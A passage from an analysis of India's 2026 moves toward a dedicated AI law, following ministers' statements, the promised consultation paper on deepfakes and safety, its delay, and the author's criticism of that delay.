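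Krishnan gave a more useful explanation in early July, when he said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI caused but that the risks were changing and might need dedicated legislation. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, names cyber threats and deepfakes as the main worries. On 9 July Krishnan said the government would start consulting stakeholders and drafting a law, which Nadkarni contrasted with the preference the government had stated as recently as December. Krishnan's two positions are technically consistent, because in December he had allowed for a law if one was absolutely necessary. Still, a company that had planned around the December statement had about seven months before the policy changed.

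Vaishnaw then said on 8 October that a consultation paper would come out within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, meaning one that combines legal duties with technical measures, such as the markers that identify synthetic media. Vaishnaw thought that legislation alone could not govern AI.

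According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), the government's paper would concentrate on safety and deepfakes, and would also cover skills and ensuring that nobody is left behind. Vaishnaw said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks. This could mean imposing legal duties on companies or leaving the problem to them. The emphasis on deepfakes is a little surprising, because binding rules on them had applied in India since February. A new law would need to cover what those rules leave out, such as developers who are not intermediaries.

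On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that the consultation would begin in the coming weeks (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The original deadline was then about two weeks away.

The consultation paper was not published on time. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still not out, amid global concerns over AI and encryption. No official text therefore sets out which systems a law would cover, what their developers would have to do or who would enforce it. The ministers' remarks are compatible with anything from a short act on deepfakes and cybersecurity to a general statute with risk categories like the EU's.

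MeitY's reason for the delay resembles Mehra's 2023 argument that a comprehensive law might quickly go out of date. It is a fair reason to spend a few more weeks on a paper that deals with the most advanced models, but it is weak grounds for a longer delay, because newer models will come out next year too and some of the likely duties do not depend on them. For instance, a requirement to test a loan-scoring tool for caste bias would be the same whichever model the tool used.
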